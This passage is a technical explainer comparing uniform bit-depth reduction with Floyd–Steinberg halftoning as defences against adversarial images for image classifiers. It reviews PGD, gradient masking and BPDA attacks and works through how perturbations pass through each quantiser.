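# Halftoning and other non-linear input quantisation as defences against adversarial images

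## What is an adversarial image, and why would rounding pixel values help?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier misclassifies it. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial images. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one neural network can cause other networks to err.

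Many defences retrain or redesign the network. It takes less work to leave the network unchanged and coarsen the image before classification, in the hope that this removes the small adversarial alteration along with the fine detail. The simplest method, uniform quantisation (or bit-depth reduction), rounds each pixel independently to one of a few evenly spaced levels. Halftoning also leaves only a few levels but passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) applies halftoning to the input of large vision models without retraining them.

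### The perturbation and its budget

A digital image is an array of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Ordinary files allow 256 values for each number. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so that one grey level is 1/255. Write $x$ for an image that the classifier $f$ gets right, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The image $x+\delta$ is adversarial if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

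A targeted attack must make the model predict one particular wrong class rather than just any wrong class. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is a proxy for whether the two pictures still look alike to a human, which is hard to put into a formula. Without a budget the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat.

Two ways of measuring $\delta$ matter here. The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. A max-norm limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number in the image by up to eight grey levels. The 2-norm, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean distance. Limiting it restricts the overall change, which the attacker can divide among the values in any way. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, has $32\times32\times3=3072$ numbers. Moving all of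 them by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of about 1.74. Under the same 2-norm limit, the attacker could instead move three of the numbers from 0 all the way to 1. Rounding has some chance of erasing a faint change spread over the whole picture and practically none of erasing three huge ones, so how well a rounding defence appears to work depends heavily on which norm is used to limit the attack.

### Projected gradient descent

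To find a perturbation, the attacker starts with a loss function $L$, whose value grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these rates in one pass.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step: it moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the loop essentially as

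$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, maps any image to the nearest one within the budget. (Despite the name, the loop climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative loss.) Under the max norm, projection just clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of where it started. Lo and Patel (2021), in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, for instance, ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 and five steps of 3/255. A pixel that starts at grey level 100 and moves upward each time goes to 103, then 106, then 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108. Under the 2-norm, projection shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion until its length fits.

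PGD often starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the image, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better peaks. This work is a large part of why PGD became a standard test. But the conjecture concerns attacks on ordinary networks, whose gradients carry information that a rounding step removes.

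### What the attacker knows

The defended pipeline applies a preprocessing step $T$ to the input and computes $f(T(x))$. The defender succeeds if $f(T(x+\delta))$ is the correct label even though $f(x+\delta)$ is not. How hard this is depends on what information and resources the attacker had.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Function the attacker optimises against |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Not the target's weights | Another model or pipeline |
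| Oblivious | The weights of $f$; ignores $T$ | $f(x)$ |
| White-box | The weights of $f$, and $T$ | $f(T(x))$ |
| Adaptive | $T$, and how it interferes with attacks | $f(T(x))$, with a method chosen to get round $T$ |

A white-box attacker may know every detail of a defence, but is adaptive only if they use that knowledge to design the attack. They may instead run an off-the-shelf attack that the defence happens to break. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "white-box" for an attacker who has full access to the network and the defence and, if the defence is random, knows the distribution but not the particular draw. Other papers use the terms differently. Belousov and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it has the full model, but they compute their main attacks without the dithering step, which makes those attacks oblivious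 in the sense of the table. They separately test an "informed" attacker, who allows for the dithering.

An oblivious attack on a defended pipeline is a transfer attack. The attacker increases the loss of $f(x)$, and the tester then measures the result on $f(T(x))$, which is a different function of the image even though it uses the same weights. The perturbation may fail to transfer simply because the two functions are vulnerable to different perturbations. A good score against an oblivious attacker is therefore evidence that this perturbation did not transfer, but it is little evidence about whether another, equally small perturbation would defeat the defended pipeline.

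### Rounding removes the gradient

Xu and colleagues round a value $x$ between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits by the formula

$$Q(x)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1},$$

which leaves $K=2^i$ levels. The graph of $Q$ is a staircase. On every tread the slope is zero, and at every jump the slope does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss through the pipeline is the gradient at the rounded image multiplied by the slope of $Q$, and so it is zero almost everywhere. PGD then multiplies its step size by the sign of zero and goes nowhere. If it started from the original image, it hands the original image back, and the pipeline scores its ordinary clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images with the defence in place) under what looks like a strong white-box attack.

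Adversarial images still exist with rounding, however. Xu and colleagues themselves give the example of an attacker who sets every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see a plain grey square, but rounding to 1 bit turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wanted.

The name for this situation is gradient masking: a defence seems robust because the attack's gradients are useless, while images that would fool it remain within the budget. Athalye and colleagues call the variety that rounding produces "shattered gradients", meaning gradients that are missing or wrong, here because of an operation that has no usable derivative. Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, rounding included, and on the way back replaces the derivative of the rounding step with that of a smooth function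 that behaves similarly. Since a rounded image resembles the original, the obvious stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(Q(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=Q(\hat x)} .$$

The attacker takes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. This special case is the straight-through estimator. *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes a PyTorch attack library that implements it in one line of code.

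Suppose the defence rounds to 1 bit and one pixel has the value 0.48, which rounds to black. The gradient at the rounded image shows that making this pixel lighter would raise the loss. With steps of 2/255, the attacker moves the unrounded value to about 0.488, then 0.496. The rounded image has not changed yet, and without the stand-in the attacker would have had no reason to continue. The third step reaches 0.504 and flips the pixel from black to white, after a total change of six grey levels.

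The estimate is crude, and Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because no single step is exactly right. They also found that the stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When they used it in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. This could happen with the identity function because using it in both directions removes the defence from the calculation and leaves the oblivious attack.

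Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is masking gradients rather than making the model robust. If attacks without gradients do better than white-box attacks, the gradients are at fault, because a white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has. It is equally suspicious if one big step beats many small ones, or if random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images that PGD missed. Other signs are that raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate, or that an attack with no limit on the budget sometimes fails, even though the attacker could replace the entire picture. The list is incomplete, and Athalye and colleagues caution that it may not fit every case of masking.

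### The first tests of rounding

Two papers made the early case for rounding in 2017, before BPDA. Xu and colleagues argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives an attacker more ways to alter them. People can easily read black-and-white pictures, for example. Merging many nearly identical inputs into one, which the paper calls "squeezing", should leave fewer useful perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rounding with a cut-off at 0.5 means that a shift of 0.30 in either direction cannot change the rounded value of any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. Most pixels fall in those ranges because they show either ink or blank paper.

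They attacked the first 100 correctly classified images of each dataset with oblivious attacks, in which the attacker had the full model but did not know about the rounding. On MNIST, rounding to 1 bit raised accuracy, averaged over the attacks, from 13.0% to 62.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. On ImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, rounding to 4 bits raised average accuracy under attack from 2.8% to 52.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

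That average hides a large difference between attacks, which matters for everything built on PGD. On ImageNet, 4-bit rounding restored accuracy to 82–84% against the Carlini–Wagner 2-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Against the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, it restored accuracy to only 4%, even though that attack had changed no value by more than about one grey level. Xu and colleagues suspected that the iterative method does well because it makes larger changes, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 do not fit this explanation well. The iterative method's perturbations there were smaller, in both the max norm and the 2-norm, than those of the Carlini–Wagner max-norm attack, yet 4-bit rounding left 29% accuracy against the iterative method and at least 69% against Carlini–Wagner. The comparison is imperfect because the Carlini–Wagner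 attacks aimed at one chosen wrong class and the iterative method at any wrong class, but perturbation size alone does not seem to explain the difference.

Xu and colleagues thought rounding was too weak to use alone, even against attackers unaware of it. They used it to detect adversarial images by comparing the network's output on an image with its output on squeezed copies and flagging large differences. Combined with smoothing filters, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on the other two datasets. The same year, Warren He and colleagues published an adaptive attack that defeated one configuration of the detector.

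*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared rounding to 3 bits with four other transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation (rebuilding a smoother image from a random subset of pixels) and quilting (rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones). Its "gray-box" attacker, who knows the network but not the transformation, is the same as the oblivious attacker described earlier.

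Their experiments also show that the choice of source model matters a lot. In one, they retrained a network on transformed images and tested it with a full transfer attack, computed on the original network. Retraining greatly improved every defence, and quilting withstood 80–90% of the attacks. In another, they gave the attacker the retrained network, still without the transformation, and found that bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defences. The rounding step at test time was the same in both experiments, so much of the protection in the transfer test seems to have come from the attacker using the wrong weights. Any comparison of rounding with halftoning by transfer attack has to account for this.

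Guo and colleagues argued that rounding is a weak defence because it is deterministic. They thought a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable, so that even an attacker who knows it cannot easily get around it. This amounts to recommending gradient masking, and within months Athalye and colleagues had used adaptive attacks to reduce the accuracy of Guo's defence to 0%.

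## How does halftoning differ from uniform bit-depth reduction?

Halftoning comes from printing. A laser printer can only place a dot of toner or leave the paper bare, so it shows grey by varying the number of dots in each small area, and the eye blends them from a normal distance. A digital halftone does the same with pixels. Each pixel takes one of very few values, but the average over a small patch stays close to that patch's average in the original. Uniform quantisation gives each pixel the nearest available value, without regard to the patch's average.

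### Rounding to K levels

The rounding formula of Xu and colleagues counts in bits, so the number of levels has to be a power of two. In terms of the number of levels $K$ it becomes

$$Q_K(x)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((K-1)\,x\big)}{K-1}.$$

The levels run from 0 to 1 in steps of $\Delta=1/(K-1)$, and the cut-offs lie halfway between neighbouring levels. With $K=2$ there is one cut-off, at 0.5, between black and white. With $K=3$ the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.75. No value moves by more than $\Delta/2$. In a colour image the formula applies to each of the three channels separately, which leaves $K^3$ possible colours (8 for $K=2$, 27 for $K=3$ and 64 for $K=4$).

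Not every paper rounds in exactly this way. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, study how adversarial images transfer between models, and quantise to $n$ bits with

$$b=\frac{i_{\max}-i_{\min}}{2^n},\qquad Q(x)=\Big\lfloor\frac{x-i_{\min}}{b}\Big\rfloor b+\frac b2+i_{\min},$$

where $i_{\min}$ and $i_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values in the current batch of images. (They first normalise the images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.) This formula cuts the range into equal bins and outputs the middle of each bin. If the range is 0 to 1, the two levels at 1 bit are 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0 and 1. That should hardly matter to a network that trains on such images, since its first layer can absorb a fixed rescaling. At 2 bits the cut-offs differ as well: they are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, where $Q_4$ has 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. So "2-bit" is not quite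 the same operation in every paper.

### Four ways to make a picture black and white

Lo and Patel list four common halftoning algorithms. The simplest uses a fixed threshold, turning pixels above 0.5 white and all others black, which is the same as $Q_2$. Bouman (2013) notes in *Digital Halftoning*, a set of lecture slides, that a fixed threshold at the midpoint minimises squared error but still renders photographs poorly. For example, if the values in a cloudy sky all lie between 0.55 and 0.9, thresholding picks the closer of black and white at every pixel and turns the whole sky white.

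Random dithering draws a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel of value 0.45 then has a 45% chance of turning white, so a patch has the right brightness on average. But among 20 such pixels, the number of white ones has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, and this random variation produces clumps that make the picture grainy. Ulichney (1999), in *Review of halftoning techniques*, sorts halftones by how their patterns look and calls this one "white noise". White noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, so it contains coarse blotches as well as fine grain.

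Ordered dithering replaces the random thresholds with a small fixed table, repeated across the image like tiles. Bouman starts from an index matrix $I$, which gives the order in which the pixels of a tile switch on as the tile gets lighter, and converts it to thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, for an $N\times N$ tile,

$$T(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)+0.5}{N^2},\qquad I_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

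The $2\times2$ tile has thresholds of 0.375 and 0.625 in its top row and 0.875 and 0.125 in its bottom row. On a flat grey of 0.45, two pixels in four turn white, for an average of 0.5. A larger tile can match the grey more closely because an $N\times N$ tile can show $N^2+1$ shades. With an $8\times8$ tile, 29 of the 64 pixels turn white and the average is 0.453. If consecutive thresholds sit side by side, the white pixels grow as a single blob as the grey gets lighter, which suits printers that cannot place isolated dots reliably. Bayer's 1973 matrices scatter the white pixels and keep more detail. In both arrangements, whether a pixel turns white depends only on its own value and its position in the tile.

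Floyd and Steinberg (1976) introduced the last of the four, error diffusion, in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Spatial Greyscale*. Error diffusion thresholds each pixel, records how much brightness this added or removed, and adjusts the next pixels to compensate.

### Twenty grey pixels

The simplest form of error diffusion works along one row and adds each pixel's whole rounding error to the pixel on its right. Deussen and Isenberg (2013) give pseudocode for it. Suppose a row has 20 pixels, all with value 0.45, and the only available values are black (0) and white (1). Rounding turns all 20 black, so the average falls from 0.45 to 0.

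With error diffusion, the first pixel also becomes black. Its value drops from 0.45 to 0, and the algorithm adds the missing 0.45 to the second pixel. This raises the second pixel to 0.90, so it becomes white. That is 0.10 too bright, so the algorithm subtracts 0.10 from the third pixel, which starts at 0.35. The first ten pixels go as follows.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
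| Value plus incoming error | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error passed on | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The next ten pixels alternate, starting with white. The row has 9 white pixels out of 20, an average of exactly 0.45.

This is no accident of the numbers. Write $f_i$ for the original value of pixel $i$, $b_i$ for its output and $e_i$ for the error it passes on. Then $b_i=f_i+e_{i-1}-e_i$. When we add this up along the row, every error except the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and

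$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i-e_n .$$

The error never exceeds 0.5 in either direction, so the total brightness of the row is off by at most half a white pixel, however long the row is. With rounding, the errors in a flat region all have the same sign and add up.

Error diffusion, however, makes larger errors at individual pixels. Rounding moved every pixel in the row by 0.45, while error diffusion moved eleven of them by 0.45 and nine by 0.55, which raised the mean squared error from about 0.20 to about 0.25. In general, rounding moves a value by at most half a step, while error diffusion can move it by up to a full step. A halftone is therefore a less accurate copy than plain rounding at individual pixels, although its average over a patch is closer to the original.

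Omohundro (1990), in *Floyd-Steinberg Dithering*, likens the one-dimensional scheme to Bresenham's method for drawing a sloping line on a grid of pixels. That method also keeps a running error and steps sideways whenever the error crosses a threshold. Deussen and Isenberg describe a flaw in rendering pictures with the one-dimensional scheme: neighbouring rows collect nearly the same errors, so their dots line up in vertical patterns. In a flat grey area, the rows would be identical and the dots would form stripes.

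### The Floyd–Steinberg algorithm

Floyd–Steinberg dithering avoids the stripes by sending part of each error to the row below. It visits the pixels in raster order, from left to right along the top row, then along the next row, and so on. Let $i$ be the row and $j$ the column. At each pixel it does the following:

1. It adds the errors that have arrived from earlier pixels to the original value: $\hat I(i,j)=I(i,j)+\sum_{m,n}h(m,n)\,e(i-m,j-n)$.
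2. It outputs $Q(i,j)=1$ if $\hat I(i,j)>0.5$, and 0 otherwise.
3. It computes the error $e(i,j)=\hat I(i,j)-Q(i,j)$.
4. It passes the error on to four pixels that it has not yet visited, in the proportions

$$h=\frac1{16}\begin{bmatrix}0&*&7\\3&5&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The star marks the current pixel. So 7/16 of the error goes to the right, 3/16 to the lower left, 5/16 straight down and 1/16 to the lower right. (Step 1 of a later pixel and step 4 of an earlier one describe the same transfer, from the receiving and the sending end.)

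In a flat grey area of 0.45, the top-left pixel becomes black, with an error of 0.45. Its right neighbour receives 7/16 of that error, about 0.197, which raises it to 0.647, so it becomes white, with an error of −0.353. The third pixel receives −0.154, drops to 0.296 and becomes black. Errors also pass to the second row, so it starts from different values than the first, which breaks up the stripes.

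Lo and Patel's printed pseudocode swaps the row and column indices, so a reimplementation of their defence should follow their filter, given above, instead. As printed, the pseudocode sends 7/16 of the error down, 5/16 to the right, and 3/16 to the upper-right pixel, which already has its final value. That 3/16 would be lost, and the averages would drift.

Deussen and Isenberg say that the weights came from experiments, and the inventors wanted a flat mid-grey to come out as a checkerboard. Other weights also work. Omohundro uses 3/8 for the right and lower pixels and 1/8 for the two diagonal ones, and a filter that Jarvis, Judice and Ninke published in 1976 spreads the error over twelve pixels in three rows. The weights must add up to 1 to preserve brightness, although some of the error is still lost at the picture's borders.

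The value in step 1 can lie between −0.5 and 1.5, so Omohundro warns that adding the errors directly into an ordinary 8-bit image makes many pixels overflow or underflow and badly degrades the result. He suggests storing the errors in a separate array, which needs to hold only slightly more than one row of numbers.

Bouman rearranges the steps to show what kind of noise the algorithm leaves behind. Substituting step 1 into step 3 gives

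$$I(i,j)-Q(i,j)=e(i,j)-\sum_{m,n}h(m,n)\,e(i-m,j-n).$$

The left side is the visible difference between picture and halftone, and the right side is the rounding error minus a weighted average of nearby rounding errors. If the error changes slowly across the image, the two terms on the right nearly cancel. This leaves mainly the error that changes sharply from one pixel to the next, and human vision is less sensitive to such fine detail. Ulichney (1988) introduced the name "blue noise" for noise confined to high spatial frequencies, found it well suited to halftoning, and produced it with a randomly perturbed version of error diffusion. The perturbation helps because plain error diffusion leaves visible regular textures in some shades. According to Omohundro, varying the threshold randomly around the midpoint is enough. The averages stay right because the algorithm still passes on whatever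 error results.

Error diffusion also sharpens the image. Bouman models the rounding error as partly correlated with the image, with a weight of 0.55 for the Floyd–Steinberg filter and 0.8 for the Jarvis, Judice and Ninke filter. He shows that the effect resembles unsharp masking, a standard way to strengthen edges. Lo and Patel expect this to help recognition. Any comparison between a halftone and a rounded image therefore also compares a sharpened image with an unsharpened one.

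### More levels, and colour

The same algorithm can produce $K$ levels if $Q_K$ replaces the threshold in step 2 and the other steps stay the same. Omohundro described this in 1990, and Belousov and colleagues use it with 2 to 20 levels per colour channel. On the row of 20 pixels with $K=3$, rounding gives 0.5 everywhere. One-dimensional error diffusion gives eighteen pixels of 0.5 and two black ones, so the average is again exactly 0.45. The extra levels make the dots fainter as well as rarer, because a pixel now changes by at most 0.5 instead of 1. As $K$ grows, the halftone and the rounded image both approach the original, so the difference between them shrinks.

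Ordered dithering also works with more than two levels, but the offsets in the tile must then span one step between levels instead of the whole range from black to white. Ulichney (1999) presents an efficient method for numbers of levels that are not powers of two.

For colour, Lo and Patel run the algorithm on the red, green and blue channels independently. With $K=2$, every pixel is one of eight saturated colours. Omohundro describes an alternative in which each pixel takes the nearest colour from a fixed list, so its red output depends on its green and blue values too. The error, a vector of three numbers, goes to the neighbours. He reports surprisingly good pictures from a list of just four colours: black, red, green and blue.

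### What "non-linear" means here

Ravikumar and colleagues call halftoning a "non-linear quantization scheme" to distinguish it from their evenly spaced bins. Belousov and colleagues likewise describe Floyd–Steinberg dithering as "non-linear, spatially varying, input-dependent". Halftoning is non-linear, but so is rounding, so the word does not distinguish them. A function is linear only if adding two inputs always adds the outputs. Rounding fails this test because $Q_2(0.3)+Q_2(0.3)=0$, but $Q_2(0.6)=1$. The only non-linear step in the Floyd–Steinberg algorithm is the threshold, which is the same one that 1-bit rounding uses. The error diffusion added to it is weighted addition, which is linear.

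Engineers also call a quantiser non-linear when its levels are unevenly spaced. In a dark photograph, for example, most values may lie below 0.3. Only one of four evenly spaced levels would fall in that range, at 0, but an uneven set could place three there. Floyd–Steinberg dithering normally uses evenly spaced levels, as rounding does, so it doesn't count as non-linear in this sense.

A quantisation scheme can differ from uniform rounding in three separate ways: its output at one pixel may depend on neighbouring pixels, its levels may be unevenly spaced, or it may involve randomness.

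| Scheme | Depends on neighbouring pixels | Unevenly spaced levels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rounding, including the fixed threshold | No | No | No |
| Random threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Ordered dither matrix | No, only on position | No | No |
| Floyd–Steinberg error diffusion | Yes | No | No |
| Error diffusion with random thresholds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rounding to levels fitted to the image's values | Only through the choice of levels | Yes | No |

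These properties can be combined freely. For example, when a program reduces a photograph to a fitted palette of 256 colours and diffuses the error, each pixel's output depends on its neighbours and the levels are unevenly spaced. Researchers have tested few of these combinations as defences. Belousov and colleagues list uneven spacing and controlled randomness among the directions their work leaves open.

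Ordinary Floyd–Steinberg dithering thus differs from uniform rounding because each pixel's output depends on its neighbours. The four weights pass errors only to immediate neighbours, but those errors already include contributions from earlier pixels. In principle, a pixel's output can therefore depend on everything to its left in the same row and on a region that widens with each row above. Two pixels with the same original value can come out differently, which never happens with uniform rounding.

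### How much more of the picture a network can use

Halftoning preserves local averages, but a classifier may not benefit from them. One way to test this is to train a network from scratch on each kind of input and compare clean accuracy. Ravikumar and colleagues did this with ResNet-18, a common small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (equally small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet, then used the models to study transfer attacks.

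| Input to ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.33% | 72.55% | 55.73% |
| 4-bit | 93.42% | 71.10% | 55.09% |
| 2-bit | 88.22% | 62.66% | 50.12% |
| Halftone | 86.99% | 58.95% | 46.95% |
| 1-bit | 78.25% | 48.17% | 40.27% |

Rounding to as few as 4 bits barely lowers accuracy, but rounding to 1 bit lowers it by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100. Halftoning is more accurate than 1-bit rounding by 8.7 points on CIFAR-10, 10.8 on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet, which puts it much closer to 2-bit rounding than to 1-bit. The CIFAR-10 accuracies varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs, so the differences there are not due to chance. A different network, VGG11, produced the same ranking on both CIFAR datasets, although each result came from a single run.

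The halftoning in these experiments may not be exactly Floyd–Steinberg, since it follows an earlier design by Kodge and others for a low-power camera sensor and *TREND* does not print the algorithm. The ImageNet models are also weak. The full-precision figure in the table is 14 points below the 69.76% that the same paper gives elsewhere for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the order of the ImageNet results is probably more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

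Lo and Patel independently support the CIFAR-10 result. They definitely used the Floyd–Steinberg filter, and they also trained ResNet-18 on each type of input. They measured accuracies of 78.87% for 1-bit rounding and 88.57% for halftones, compared with 94.03% for unaltered images.

All of these networks were exposed to dots during training. Without that exposure, the result at two levels is reversed. Belousov and colleagues tested a small version of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, on classifying photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, leaving its 21 million parameters unchanged. It scored 94.89% on unaltered images. With three levels, it scored higher with dithering (91.74%) than with rounding (85.85%), but with two levels it scored 27.52% with dithering and 61.86% with rounding.

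The dithered images still contained the information needed to classify them. When Belousov and colleagues blurred the two-level images before classification, accuracy rose to 89.25% on the dithered images, close to the 90.83% for original photographs with the same blur, but only to 63.96% on the rounded images. Blurring replaces each pixel with a local average, which error diffusion preserves and rounding does not. The dots themselves seem to cause errors in a model that was not trained on halftones, so the clean accuracy of a dithering defence depends on the model as well as the number of levels.

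## What happens to a small perturbation inside each quantiser?

Lo and Patel write that error diffusion halftoning "can remove adversarial perturbations" from an image while keeping it recognisable. Both quantisers follow rules simple enough that this claim can be tested by calculation. The calculations need assumptions about the image, mainly about how its pixel values are distributed. They show what happens to the perturbation, but not how accurately a given network will classify the quantised image.

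### Rounding erases most changes and enlarges the rest

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. The rounded output stays the same unless a cut-off lies between the old and new values, in which case it jumps by a full step of $1/(K-1)$. With two levels and $\epsilon = 8/255$, a pixel at 0.40 can reach only 0.431 and stays black, but a pixel at 0.49 can reach 0.521 and turn white, an output change about 32 times $\epsilon$.

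An attacker can push a pixel value across a cut-off if it lies within $\epsilon$ of it, which gives each of the $K-1$ cut-offs a vulnerable strip of width $2\epsilon$. If pixel values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the strips do not overlap, the attacker can change the quantised level of a share $2\epsilon(K-1)$ of the values by choosing the right direction for each one. For 1-bit rounding at $\epsilon = 8/255$, the share is 6.3%, or about 193 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

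An oblivious attacker chooses directions without regard to the cut-offs, so only about half of those values cross. Take a fixed upward shift of $\epsilon$. A share $(K-1)\epsilon$ of the values crosses a cut-off, and each of them moves by $1/(K-1)$. The average change is

$$(K-1)\,\epsilon\times\frac{1}{K-1}=\epsilon .$$

The number of levels cancels out, so under this assumption rounding passes on the perturbation at full strength on average, but as a few large jumps instead of many small changes. This increases its 2-norm. On a CIFAR-10 image with 1-bit rounding, about 96 values change by 1 each, which raises the 2-norm from 1.74 to 9.8.

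Whether the average matters depends on how the network combines its inputs. As a rough approximation, if the loss changes by an equally weighted sum of the changes in pixel values, and the attacker moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the harmful direction, 1-bit rounding leaves the expected effect on the loss unchanged. The actual effect varies with how many values lie near the cut-off, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the expected effect. If only thirty or so values mattered, the standard deviation would be as large as the expected effect. A perturbation spread over many pixels should therefore survive rounding better than one that relies on a few. This estimate may be wrong because the jumps are large, and a network's response to large changes need not be a weighted sum.

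The estimate fits one of the odder results from Xu and colleagues, whose 4-bit rounding on ImageNet worked well against the Carlini–Wagner 2-norm attack but barely helped against the basic iterative method. The iterative method shifted values by at most about one grey level. With 16 levels, a shift of that size moves about 5.9% of evenly spread values across a cut-off. Each of those values changes by 17 grey levels, so the average shift is still one grey level. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes its perturbation as small as possible, which leaves little margin, so the random variation from rounding may be enough to undo it.

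Pixel values in real pictures are not evenly spread. On MNIST, most values cluster far from the cut-off, so rounding erases even large changes to them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that photographs lack such well-separated clusters. In a smooth part of a photograph, neighbouring pixels have similar values and tend to flip together. For example, if a patch of sky brightens steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over 200 pixels, rounding to 1 bit turns it into a black area and a white area with a sharp edge between them. Making the whole sky lighter by 8/255 moves that edge by about 16 pixels and changes nothing else.

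*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) describes rounding as adding low-magnitude noise that depends on local brightness and is therefore similar at neighbouring pixels. The paper argues that this similarity makes the noise more like an adversarial perturbation than random noise would be. Its method adds uniform random noise before rounding to soften the effect of the bin edges.

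*Defensive Quantization* (2019) finds that rounding the intermediate values inside a network removes small perturbations but enlarges sufficiently large ones. Each layer amplifies the perturbation, so even one that starts small can grow large enough for rounding to enlarge it further. For evenly spread values, however, rounding never reduces the mean squared change, because the average change stays at $\epsilon$ and the mean of the squares can't be less than the square of the mean. Any reduction must come from values that lie away from the cut-offs, as they do on MNIST.

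### The row of grey pixels, made slightly lighter

The row of 20 identical pixels from the one-dimensional example shows how differently the two methods respond to a uniform shift.

| Value of all 20 pixels | White pixels after rounding | White pixels after error diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.53 | 20 | 11 |

Raising the row from 0.45 to 0.50 leaves every rounded pixel black, so rounding removes the perturbation. The halftone gains one white dot, and its average rises from 0.45 to 0.50, matching the original. Raising the row by the same amount from 0.48 to 0.53 turns all 20 rounded pixels white, which moves their average from 0 to 1, while the halftone again gains one dot.

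(A shift of 0.05 is nearly 13 grey levels, more than the usual budget of 8. A shift of 8/255 adds up to 0.63 of a dot over 20 pixels, so the row gains either one dot or none, depending on the error left over at the end.)

Error diffusion turns a uniform shift into a proportionate change in the density of dots, so it neither erases the shift nor amplifies it, whereas rounding can do either.

### Why a smooth perturbation passes through error diffusion

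Bouman's rearrangement of the update rules shows that this is general. With $h*e$ for the weighted sum of earlier errors that a pixel receives, it reads

$$Q=I-(\mathrm{id}-h)*e ,$$

where $\mathrm{id}$ is the filter that leaves an image unchanged. Krahmer and Lupoli (2026), in *Towards Digital Halftoning on Closed Manifolds*, derive the same identity for sigma-delta modulation, a method that engineers use to convert a signal into a stream of single bits. Error diffusion is its two-dimensional relative.

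Now run the algorithm on the perturbed image $I+\delta$, and call the new output $Q'$ and the new errors $e'$. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

$$Q'-Q=\delta-(\mathrm{id}-h)*(e'-e).$$

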